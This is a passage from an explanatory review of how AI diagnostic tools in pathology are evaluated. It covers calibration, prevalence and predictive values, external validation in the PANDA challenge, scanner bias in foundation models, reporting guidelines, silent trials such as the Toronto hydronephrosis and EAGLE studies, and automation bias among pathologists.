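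To check calibration, researchers plot predicted probabilities against observed rates, usually as a smooth curve. A well-calibrated tool can lose its calibration when it is used in a hospital with a different share of cancers. Suppose the prostate tool learned from patients half of whom had cancer, and it gives a new patient a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In a laboratory where one patient in ten has cancer, the odds before anyone looks at a slide are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. For the same slides, the odds should then be 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The patients would still be ranked in the same order, so the AUC would be the same in both laboratories.

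Developers can also cause the same error by adding extra cancers to the training set to give the model more to learn from. TRIPOD+AI has an item that covers this practice and any later step to correct the probabilities. Many papers do not check for the error. Collins describes a review of 228 articles on models for chronic lung disease, most of them from before the machine-learning era. Of these articles, 78% did not assess calibration and 24% did not assess how well the model separated patients with and without the outcome.

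### Predictive values and prevalence

A pathologist with a marked set in front of them wants to know the chance that it contains cancer. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The positive predictive value is the chance that a marked set contains cancer. For the hypothetical tool in its own laboratory, where half the patients have cancer, it is 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.05), or 90.6%. Where a tenth of the patients have cancer, it falls to 0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.090), or 51.6%. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unmarked set is free of cancer, rises as cancer becomes rarer.

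| Patients with cancer, of 1,000 | Marked, with cancer | Marked, without cancer | Missed cancers | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 | 643 | 33 | 27 | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| 500 | 480 | 50 | 20 | 90.6% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 96 | 90 | 4 | 51.6% | 99.5% |

Test sets often contain a higher proportion of cancers than a laboratory's usual cases. In one of PANDA's test sets, 222 of the 330 biopsies (67%) contained a tumour. A developer who tested the invented tool on such a mix could truthfully report a positive predictive value of 95%, which would badly mislead a laboratory with few cancers. High negative predictive values need the same caution. The value in the last row is 99.5%, but a rule that called every patient in that laboratory cancer-free would be right 90% of the time.

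The safest practice is for authors to report sensitivity and specificity, and for each laboratory to calculate the predictive values from its own prevalence. This still assumes that sensitivity stays at 96%, but it may be lower in a laboratory with fewer cancers if a larger share of them are small, early tumours, which are harder to find.

### What happens on data from elsewhere

External validation can reveal that a model relies on features of one hospital's stain or scanner, because those features are absent from the new data. But a model that performs well at one new hospital may still fail at the next. Collins and colleagues therefore write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation".

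Radiology has the best evidence on how models usually perform on external data. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 published algorithms. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, note that performance fell on external data for 70 of the 86. About a quarter lost more than 10%, according to *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, which cites the same review. The external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, so chance explains some of the changes, but chance alone would have raised performance about as often as it lowered it. The studies covered too many diseases and measures for Yu and colleagues to calculate an average loss.

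*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a larger review of methods in the field, covers 109 studies that validated algorithms at outside institutions. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison with internal results, performance fell by 6% on average. Changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, though 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Most algorithms therefore lose a little performance at outside institutions and a few fail badly, and developers can't tell from internal results which to expect.

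*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a meta-analysis of machine-learning tests for the autoimmune disease lupus, reports a pooled sensitivity of 92% for the 20 studies with only internal validation and 90% for the nine with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the external group, the range to expect in a new study, ran from 32% to 99%. A hospital considering such a test therefore could not rely on the 90% average.

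Models sometimes perform better in external validation than in internal validation. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. Yu and colleagues advise caution about such gains, because the external data may have leaked into development or may not represent ordinary patients.

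Claims that a model performs as well as doctors need to be tested on external data, just as claims of accuracy do. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals. Only 25 reported external validation, and only 14 of those tested the model and the professionals on the same external sample.

### PANDA: the same algorithms in three settings

The PANDA challenge is the closest real counterpart to the invented tool, and its design was unusually strict. The organisers released 10,616 biopsies from 2,113 patients at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Sweden. After the competition, they chose 15 teams and ran those teams' algorithms on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from another Swedish laboratory. No team had access to either of these external sets.

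Bulten and colleagues report results for a representative algorithm, the one with the median average of sensitivity and specificity. On the internal validation set, its sensitivity was 99.7% and its specificity 92.9%. Sensitivity fell only slightly on the external sets, to 98.6% on the American set and 97.7% on the Swedish one, but specificity fell to 75.2% and 84.3%. The algorithm therefore raised false alarms on about 25 of every 100 benign American biopsies, compared with 7 of every 100 in the internal set. In a laboratory where a tenth of the cases are cancer, that change would cut the positive predictive value from 61% to 31%.

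The cut-offs are the most likely cause. The teams had only European tuning biopsies to set them with, and a cut-off too low for the new slides would produce high sensitivity and low specificity. A comparison with 20 American pathologists on 237 of the American biopsies is consistent with this explanation. The representative algorithm found more cancers than the representative pathologist (sensitivity 96.4% versus 91.9%) but raised many more false alarms (specificity 75.0% versus 95.0%).

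Disagreement between European and American experts is a less likely cause, because when Bulten and colleagues had each group review biopsies from the other's continent, the majority opinions agreed closely. The organisers had chosen the 15 teams partly for their scores on the internal validation set, so those scores are probably slightly too high. The Swedish external set may also have been easier than it seems, because the pathologist who labelled it had also labelled the Swedish training biopsies.

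Bulten and colleagues suggest adjusting the models with a sample of slides from each new site. This would probably recover much of the lost specificity, but the developers would then need to test the adjusted models on different slides from that site.

The challenge also scored biopsies one at a time. A tool that marks whole patients, like the invented one, would need a much higher specificity for each biopsy, because a patient has a dozen or so biopsies and each is another chance for a false alarm.

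### The pathology evidence taken together

The largest summary of accuracy in the field is *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a 2024 meta-analysis by McGenity, Clarke and colleagues. They searched three databases in June 2022 for studies of any AI that diagnosed any disease from whole-slide images, and found 100, of which they could pool 48. Mean sensitivity was 96.3% (95% confidence interval 94.1–97.7%) and mean specificity was 93.3% (90.5–95.4%), so the invented tool's accuracy is fairly ordinary.

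The pooled figures describe a typical study. The plain averages are lower, probably because a few poor results pull them down. The 48 cancer models had plain averages of 92% and 89%. The eight urology models, most of them for prostate cancer, averaged 95% and 96%.

McGenity and colleagues also assessed the risk of bias with QUADAS-2, which QUADAS-3 has since replaced. Of the 100 studies, 99 had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias or a doubt about whether the study applied to the review's question. An "unclear" rating usually means that a paper left out information, so these studies were not necessarily wrong. Of the 48 pooled studies, 16 had an unclear risk of bias from the reference standard, and none had a high risk. Patient selection was the more serious problem. It carried a high or unclear risk in 42 of the 48, often because the researchers had not taken patients consecutively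 or at random, or did not say whether they had. Many studies also did not make clear whether training and test data had mixed.

Models with external validation had higher mean sensitivity (95% against 91%) and specificity (92% against 87%) than models without it. These are different models, so the comparison does not measure how one model's performance changes at a new hospital. Groups that can obtain outside data may also have more and better training data. McGenity and colleagues add that even the studies with external validation often gave raw figures only for their internal tests.

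The test sets were small, with a median of 113 slides in the papers that gave the number. If half of those slides contained cancer, the confidence interval around a sensitivity of 96% would be about as wide as it is for 50 cancers.

### Foundation models and scanners

The search for the meta-analysis ended before foundation models became a common starting point for pathology tools. A foundation model converts each tile into a list of numbers, and a developer then trains a small classifier on those numbers with labelled slides. This takes far fewer labelled slides than training a network from scratch. Because foundation model makers use slides from many sources, developers might also hope that the resulting tools would work better with new scanners.

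So far this hope has been only partly justified. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), from the company Lunit, tested the models on images of the same tissue from several scanners, so any change in output had to come from the scanner, and found that the bias persisted. The Lunit researchers then added a step to the final training that rewards the model for producing similar numbers for the same tissue, whichever scanner made the image. With this step, a tool that predicts mutations in the EGFR gene, which guide cancer treatment, generalised notably better across scanners and predicted the mutations at least as well as before.

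Newer benchmarks measure how much a model groups images by tissue rather than by hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested ten models with PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index is based on which images a model places close together. If a cancer tile's nearest neighbours are cancer tiles from other hospitals, the model is grouping mainly by biology, but if they are normal tiles from the same hospital, it is grouping by stain or scanner.

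Two other benchmarks include prostate tissue. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) includes prostate biopsies from several centres and other tissues whose colours differ visibly between hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) compares seven models on prostate cancer, and its background figures show that accuracy and robustness can favour different models. It describes the two UNI models as strong on the PANDA biopsies, while Virchow2 ranks near the top in other benchmarks for representing biology rather than the hospital the tissue came from. The UNI models are also licensed only for research, so a company could not build a commercial tool on them.

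Stain and scanner bias can be corrected without retraining a model from scratch. The method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trains on matched public images and changes only a small part of each model. It also improved performance on most of the diagnostic tasks tried.

These benchmarks score the numbers inside a model, but a laboratory needs to know whether the model's marks change. The developers of the prostate tool could check this fairly easily by scanning the slides of their 200 test patients again on a second scanner and counting the marks that change. If the tool marked 10 more of the 100 patients without cancer on the second scan and removed no marks from the others, its specificity would have fallen from 90% to 80% with no change in the tissue.

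Foundation models also make it harder to tell whether test data are external. If a model was trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, testing a tool built on that model on the same collection is not external validation. Some makers do not disclose their training data, and Kachmar and colleagues acknowledge that their method for appraising studies has no solution for undisclosed overlap.

### Choosing a reporting guideline

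Four guidelines cover most papers of this type. Which one applies depends on what the paper claims, and the same tool could come under any of the first three.

| Guideline | For a paper that | Size | Main additions to its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | develops or evaluates a model that estimates the probability of a disease or future event | 27 items, 52 with sub-items | Machine learning, fairness, results for subgroups, open science, and patient and public involvement |
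| STARD-AI (September 2025) | scores a test's answers against a reference standard | 40 items, 18 of the items and sub-items new or modified | Sources and labelling of data, how developers built the test, bias, and access to data and code |
| CLAIM (2024 update) | uses AI on medical images | 44 items, previously 42 | Standard answers of yes, no or not applicable, and clearer terms for testing |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | develops, adapts or evaluates a large language model | 19 items, 50 sub-items | Prompts, human oversight, and performance on each type of task |

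TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which Collins and colleagues say authors should no longer use. The old version assumed a regression model, which authors can print in full as an equation. This isn't possible for a neural network, so the new version lets authors provide code, a file or an online interface for running the model. Each item is labelled for development, evaluation or both, and a team that only tests someone else's model can skip the development-only items. Collins and colleagues settled the items through two rounds of expert voting, usually with a threshold of 70% agreement. The item on patient and public involvement received 69%, but the organisers kept it for the final meeting, which included two members of the public, and it is now item 19.

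STARD-AI extends STARD 2015, which was written for tests in general and does not cover how a test was trained. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues consulted over 240 people for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). The full list, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, requires authors to state who labelled the data and with what experience, which devices captured the images, how many cases went into each part of the data, and which cut-offs they fixed beforehand and which they explored afterwards. An item on external data covers how the new patients differ from the original ones, which readers need to know when specificity drops, as it did in PANDA.

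CLAIM appeared in 2020 and is based on STARD. It covers the model itself in more detail, with items on the starting weights, the training method, how the developers chose the final version and whether they combined several models. A reader would learn from these items how many versions the developers had tried.

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for studies that use large language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, made it modular, so only 14 of the 19 main items apply to every study. A language model's answer depends on the wording of the request. It can also give different answers to the same question, and *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* gives this as a reason why TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM are not enough. The developers of the prostate tool might need TRIPOD-LLM if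 they used a language model to identify patients with cancer from thousands of old pathology reports, and then published a test of how well it did so.

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), also provides a 44-item checklist for foundation models. It covers images as well as text, but two of its six sections, on prompts and randomness, would hardly apply to a model that only converts tiles into numbers.

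### When one paper needs two

Suppose the developers of the prostate tool write a single paper that describes how they built the model, shows how well its probabilities are calibrated, and reports the 96% and 90% results from a second hospital.

This paper needs to follow both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI. If it followed only TRIPOD+AI, it would cover the training, the calibration and the differences between the hospitals. It could still leave out the table comparing the tool's marks with the diagnoses, the benign conditions of the patients without cancer, and how the researchers handled sets on which the tool gave no clear answer. Without the benign conditions, a reader cannot tell whether the false alarms came from ordinary tissue or from inflammation that resembles cancer. STARD-AI has items on all three subjects, but none that names calibration, so a paper that followed only STARD-AI could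 satisfy every item and still not show whether the tool's probabilities were right.

*Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a consensus framework from March 2026, similarly recommends TRIPOD+AI for developing the model and STARD 2015 for comparing it with other screening tests. STARD-AI, published six months earlier, would now be the better choice for the comparison.

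If the tool shows pathologists only a mark and the paper makes no claim about probabilities, STARD-AI and CLAIM are the more natural pair. Kachmar and colleagues describe them as complementary, with STARD-AI covering the accuracy study and CLAIM covering the model and its development. Authors who combine guidelines should define their terms once, because the guidelines use different terminology. STARD-AI lists "training, validation, testing and external evaluation", while CLAIM discourages the word "validation".

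Readers should also look for the completed checklist. Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis of papers that referred to CLAIM. It found that authors often said they had followed the checklist but did not supply a completed copy.

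## Testing a tool on current cases before a trial

External validation tests a tool on another hospital's stored slides, after researchers have found the files, matched each set to its diagnosis and usually dropped the scans that would not open. In a working laboratory, slides arrive in batches, some late, and without a diagnosis. Developers therefore test a tool on current cases before they compare care with and without it. They first run a silent trial, in which the people giving care cannot see the output, and then let a few clinicians use the tool on real patients.

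### Connecting the tool to live slides

To run a silent trial of the hypothetical prostate tool, the laboratory's IT staff would set the scanning system to send the tool a copy of every new set of prostate biopsy scans. The tool would store each answer, with the time and the software version, where the reporting pathologists could not see it. The pathologists would diagnose each patient as usual, and the researchers would then compare the stored answers with the final diagnoses.

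Hiding the output from the pathologists protects patients from an untested tool. It also avoids biasing the measured accuracy, because the pathologists' diagnosis is part of the reference standard. If they could see the tool's marks, some would change a diagnosis to match, and the tool would score higher without being more accurate.

The researchers need to fix the software version and the cut-off before the first case, and include every eligible patient in a set period. They should also time each answer, because a correct mark is no use if it arrives after the pathologist has signed the report. In one of the sepsis studies that van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed, staff entered data late, which delayed the software's predictions.

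Researchers also have to decide in advance what to do when the tool marks a set that the pathologist has reported as benign. The patient may have a missed cancer, so keeping the mark hidden for months would be hard to justify. A pathologist outside the reporting team can review such sets within a few days and reopen the report if necessary. The comparison stays fair because the researchers store the tool's and the pathologist's original answers before the review.

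A silent evaluation is usually easier to get approved than a trial that changes care. In the United States it typically qualifies for a quicker form of ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, although the review board still has to decide whether the software counts as a medical device. Under the guide, researchers should also check performance in different groups of patients and test the tool on difficult images, such as torn or heavily inked pathology slides. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent evaluation of an X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service. Local governance teams approved the work as a service evaluation because it did not change patients' care. The researchers used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its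 safety case, the document explaining why a system is safe to use.

### A fault that only live data revealed

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve without treatment, and the model predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection.

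Between August and December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients, and the clinical team did not see the predictions. The AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

The researchers suspected three causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the AUC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included.

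The first silent trial was no longer a fair test, because the researchers had used it to find and fix the fault. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients, where the AUC was 0.92 from the images alone. They had chosen the cut-off to give a sensitivity of 90%, but it gave 99%, with a specificity of only 52%, so the model flagged almost half the kidneys that did not need surgery. The PANDA algorithms showed the same pattern on American slides.

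A similar fault could affect the prostate tool if a scanner update changed how strongly the files are compressed. The slides would probably look normal to a pathologist, and a test on stored slides from before the update would not reveal the problem.

### Slides that the tool cannot process

The invented laboratory runs its silent trial on 1,000 patients, 500 of whom have cancer. Of those 500, the tool marks 456, misses 19 and gives no answer for 25 because a scan is out of focus, a file is missing or the software cannot read a label. Its sensitivity across all 500 is 91.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 93%. If the developers left out the 25 patients without an answer, they could report 96% (456 of 475), as in their earlier study. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the whole interval is below 96%.

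Both figures are correct, and a good paper would report both. The 96% is the model's performance when it receives a usable image, and the 91.2% is the performance the laboratory would get.

The harm from the 25 failures depends on what the pathologist sees. If the screen shows "not analysed", the pathologist knows to read the set without help, and the tool gives false reassurance only on the 19 cancers it processed and missed. If the screen shows no mark, a failed set looks the same as a clear one, and the tool gives false reassurance on 44 cancers.

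The laboratory could also rescan the failed sets. If the tool then processed 20 of the 25 and marked 19 of those, the sensitivity would rise to 475 out of 500, or 95%. Rescanning would take technicians time, and the tool's answers might come too late for the pathologist, so the paper should report whether its figures are from before or after rescanning.

The log of failures should start from the laboratory's list of eligible patients, because the tool has no record of files that never reached it. The log should also give the reason for each failure. Random failures would affect patients with and without cancer at similar rates, but software that rejects slides with very little tissue will leave out the patients whose diagnosis is hardest.

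### Why checking only flagged cases hides the misses

Specialists' time is expensive, so researchers may be tempted to review only the sets that the tool marks, but this makes the tool's sensitivity look higher than it is. Suppose that in the silent trial the tool also could not process the sets of 20 of the 500 patients without cancer, and that it wrongly marked 48 of the other 480. It has then marked 504 sets, 456 of them with cancer. A review of those sets would show that 90% of the marks are correct. It would also seem to show a sensitivity of 100%, because the 44 other cancers are among the 496 sets that nobody checked. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it occurs whenever a test's own result decides which patients get the reference standard.

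A silent trial avoids most of this bias, because pathologists diagnose every patient anyway. But the bias can return if researchers send only some disagreements to an expert panel. They will be most interested in the 48 sets that the tool marked and the pathologist called benign. If the panel finds cancer in three of them, the tool's sensitivity rises slightly to 91.3% (459 of 503 cancers). Reviewing only these sets can raise the tool's score but not lower it, because the panel may reclassify false alarms as correct findings but will never see a cancer that both the tool and the pathologist missed.

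To estimate how many cancers both missed, the panel should also read a random sample of the 432 sets that both called benign. If it reads 108 of them, a quarter, and finds one cancer, there are probably about four in all 432. The estimated sensitivity is then 459 out of 507, or 90.5%. An estimate based on one cancer is very rough, but skipping the sample would mean assuming that both missed none.

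Prostate biopsies suit this design because the diagnosis is ready within days. In the Toronto study, researchers had to wait to see which infants later had surgery. A silent trial of a tool that predicts survival would need to last years.

### Guidance on silent trials

No reporting guideline covers silent trials specifically. DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early clinical use, applies only when the tool's output can affect a patient's care, which rules them out. For the prostate tool, authors should use STARD-AI and report the 25 failures under STARD-AI's item on unclear results.

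The bigger gap is in advice on how to run these trials. A 2023 editorial, *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, found that hospital teams agree they should test software silently before using it. They agree much less on how to do it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on an international review of silent trials led by the university's researchers. The review found large differences in how teams ran the trials and what they measured. Some teams reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a broader review from July 2026, likewise describes the silent phase as variable and not yet standardised.

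In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for a silent trial, so a search for one term will miss studies that use another. McCradden and her colleagues belong to Project CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance on silent trials. McCradden, who leads the project, wants these trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. The group includes van der Vegt and several members of the Toronto team, so its guidance will draw on direct experience, though from people who already favour the method.

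Until the guidance appears, the questions that Kwong and colleagues suggest are a reasonable starting point:

- Have the patients, the clinical practice or the way staff collect data changed since training?
- Which groups of patients would benefit from the model, and which would it harm?
- How much time does the tool take, and does it slow the clinic down?
- Do patients and staff accept it, and does it address what matters to patients?

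They applied these questions to their own model. It produced an answer in under a minute, and a survey showed that families did not know enough about how doctors would use it. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup where they could calculate it, which they took as support for the model's safety. But the second silent trial included only six scans of girls' kidneys that needed surgery, so the 100% sensitivity for girls is weak evidence.

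Silent trials can test more than image-reading tools. The framework for generative AI in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) places them alongside pilots and staged roll-outs as the last checks before broad release. A laboratory that buys a finished product could also run a silent trial as part of its local verification.

### The EGFR trial in lung cancer

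The best-known silent trial in pathology tested a model that predicts a genetic change from an ordinary stained slide. Some lung adenocarcinomas, the most common type of lung cancer, have a mutation in the EGFR gene that makes them respond well to certain drugs. Sequencing the tumour's DNA detects EGFR mutations and many others but takes several weeks, so doctors often order a rapid EGFR test as well. The rapid test takes about two days, but it uses up tissue and leaves about one patient in four without enough for sequencing, according to Mount Sinai's *Study Shows How AI Could Help Pathologists Match Cancer Patients*.

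Researchers at Mount Sinai, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and other institutions wanted to know whether software could replace some of the rapid tests. They further trained an open-source foundation model to detect EGFR mutations and named the resulting tool EAGLE (Memorial Sloan Kettering, *MSK Research Highlights, July 15, 2025*). The dataset contained 8,461 slides, according to *Real-World Trial Validates AI for EGFR Mutation Testing in Lung Cancer*, a news report in European Medical Journal. In the silent trial, EAGLE analysed new samples at Memorial Sloan Kettering as they arrived, and the patients' doctors could not see its predictions. Mount Sinai reports that results were ready in under an hour.

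*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.847 in internal validation, 0.870 on slides from other institutions and 0.890 in the silent trial. Models don't usually do better on live cases than on their internal tests. One possible reason is that the silent trial's figure comes only from samples of the original lung tumour, which may be easier to read than samples from places where a cancer has spread. The trial was also small, with 197 such samples. If 10% to 25% of the tumours had the mutation, the sensitivity would be based on only 20 to 49 of them.

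*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* later tested EAGLE independently on 1,759 patients from Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. It reported a lower AUC of 0.83 and found that performance varied with patients' ancestry. Another model, DeepGEM, had an AUC of 0.68 on the same patients. On 463 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, EAGLE and DeepGEM had AUCs of 0.89 and 0.88, so testing on that public collection did not reveal how differently they would perform elsewhere.

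To estimate how many rapid tests EAGLE could replace, the researchers applied a simple rule to the hidden predictions. If the predicted chance of a mutation was high or low, the doctor could skip the rapid test and wait for sequencing. Otherwise, the patient would have the rapid test as usual. In the published summaries, Phuntsho and colleagues report a reduction of up to 43%, which suggests a best case, whereas Mount Sinai says that even the most conservative version of the rule could replace more than 40% of the tests.

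No patient skipped a test in this silent trial, so the reduction in rapid tests reported by European Medical Journal is only an estimate. The actual reduction would be smaller if oncologists with very ill patients ordered the rapid test whatever the software predicted. The rule also relies on the high and low predictions being right, which depends partly on calibration, and few researchers in this area check calibration. Phuntsho and colleagues found that only 10 of 705 studies adapting foundation models to medical images reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

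### Letting a few clinicians use the tool

Once a silent trial has shown that the tool works on slides from current cases, a pilot can show what happens when people see its answers. In the invented laboratory, six pathologists might use the prostate tool for two months while still reading every slide themselves.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They consulted 151 experts from 18 countries over two rounds of voting, and a group of 16 settled the final list. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would apply to almost any study. DECIDE-AI applies to a stage of testing rather than a study design, so authors may also need the guideline for their design, such as STROBE for a cohort study.

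DECIDE-AI takes its emphasis on safety from the small, early trials of new drugs, but it also draws on guidance for surgery and other complex interventions. A tool that advises a pathologist has more in common with an operation than with a tablet, because its effect depends on who uses it and how, and developers often update it. A tablet contains the same dose whoever gives it, while the result of an operation depends on the surgeon, who improves with practice and may change the technique. IDEAL, the staged pathway for surgery, therefore has stages in which surgeons refine an operation and researchers track their learning curves before any large trial. The UK Medical Research Council's guidance on complex interventions deals with similar problems in treatments that depend on people and places.

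| Subject | What DECIDE-AI expects authors to report | Example from a pilot of the prostate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited users, how experienced the users were and how much they used the tool | Six pathologists, two of them trainees, and the number of sets each one read |
| Training | How users got to know the tool, and whether they improved with practice | A one-hour session, 20 practice sets and results for each week |
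| Workflow | Where the tool fits into care, and what changed because of it | Staff now scan slides before the first reading, which adds half a day |
| Agreement | How often users departed from the tool's advice, and why | A reason for every mark that a pathologist overruled |
| Errors | How they defined and looked for errors, and which ones they found | Failed scans, marks on inflamed glands and missed tumours |
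| Safety | Risks to patients, any harm and the steps taken to limit it | A second pathologist rereads every unmarked set before the report goes out |
| Changes to the tool | What they changed, when and why, and what happened afterwards | A new cut-off in week four, with separate results for each version |

The experts disagreed about whether developers should change a tool during a study. In a comparative trial, a change can make the result impossible to interpret. Vasey and colleagues allow changes in a pilot if the researchers make them safely and report them openly, because the purpose at this stage is to improve the tool before settling on a final version. However, results from before a change are only indirect evidence about the final version. If the prostate tool's cut-off changed in week four of eight, the laboratory would have tested the trial version on only half its cases.

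They also decided that users are participants in the study, so researchers may need their consent. A comparison group is optional because a pilot is usually too small to show whether care has improved. Researchers who don't measure learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and explaining why.

Vasey and colleagues left out trust in the tool and whether users can understand its output, because researchers have no accepted way to measure either. This is a limitation, since distrust was among the most common barriers in the sepsis studies that van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed. Response rates are a poor substitute. The three groups in those studies that measured them found that staff responded to between 77% and 100% of alerts, but staff who accepted every alert without thinking would also score 100%. A pilot should report separately how often users agreed with the tool when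 it was right and when it was wrong.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a pathologist to accept a mark on a benign gland and diagnose cancer, or to overlook a tumour because the tool had not marked the set.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first measurements of this bias in pathology, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same experiment at greater length. The participants were 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, a figure laboratories need because some genetic tests fail if the sample contains too few.

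The participants judged 20 images without help, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of them. The estimates came from a real model that was accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest, so the researchers did not have to invent wrong advice.

The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold after disagreeing with it when working alone. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are the source of the 7%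 that other papers quote. The switches therefore added a net nine errors, even though the average estimate improved.

The 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20 images, the participants would have made 140 estimates with wrong advice, and the 38 overturned answers would be 27% of those.

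But some of the changes blamed on the AI were probably ordinary inconsistency. All the participants worked alone first and with the AI second, and nobody repeated the task without it. Pathologists often give a different estimate when they see the same image again, so some of the 38 answers might have changed without any advice. Some of the 29 corrections might also have happened without it.

The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. They modelled each assisted estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Ignoring the model's constant term, a participant who said 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would finish at about 29%, crossing the 25% line.

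These weights are hard to interpret. Giving weight to a second opinion is often sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that people should move about halfway towards good independent advice. A fresh estimate made without the AI would also tend to agree with it somewhat, because both reflect the same tissue. However, the effect was still present, though weaker, when the AI's estimates were poor, so the advice probably did influence people. The true effect may be smaller than 0.44.

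The number of overturned answers was the same with and without the time limit (19 of 280). Under the limit, however, the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, and the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and confidence was higher with the AI than without it, so a pathologist's confidence is not a reliable safeguard.

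The researchers acknowledge that a web experiment with a countdown and no patient history differs from routine laboratory work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases. People may also take less care when no patient is involved. Still, the rate is similar to those in other medical fields, where studies of decision software found that people abandon a correct answer for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

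A pilot is unlikely to measure well how often pathologists follow the tool's wrong answers. In 200 patients, the prostate tool would make about 14 mistakes. If pathologists followed one wrong answer in ten, there would be a 23% chance that they followed none of the 14. The developers would do better to run a separate experiment, away from patient care, with many more wrong answers than the tool normally gives. If wrong answers are too common, though, participants who notice them will stop trusting the tool and behave differently from pathologists at work.

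### Showing the output before, during or after the reading

The developers also have to choose when the pathologist sees the mark, which affects how much time the tool can save and how easily it can mislead.

If the tool's mark appears before the reading, the laboratory can put suspicious sets of slides at the top of the list, and pathologists can spend less time on the others. This timing also gives the mark the most influence, since it is the first thing the pathologist learns about the patient. Nobody records what the pathologist would have decided alone, so the pilot cannot show how many diagnoses the tool changed. Cancers the tool misses are the greatest danger, because they are among the sets that pathologists now read most quickly.

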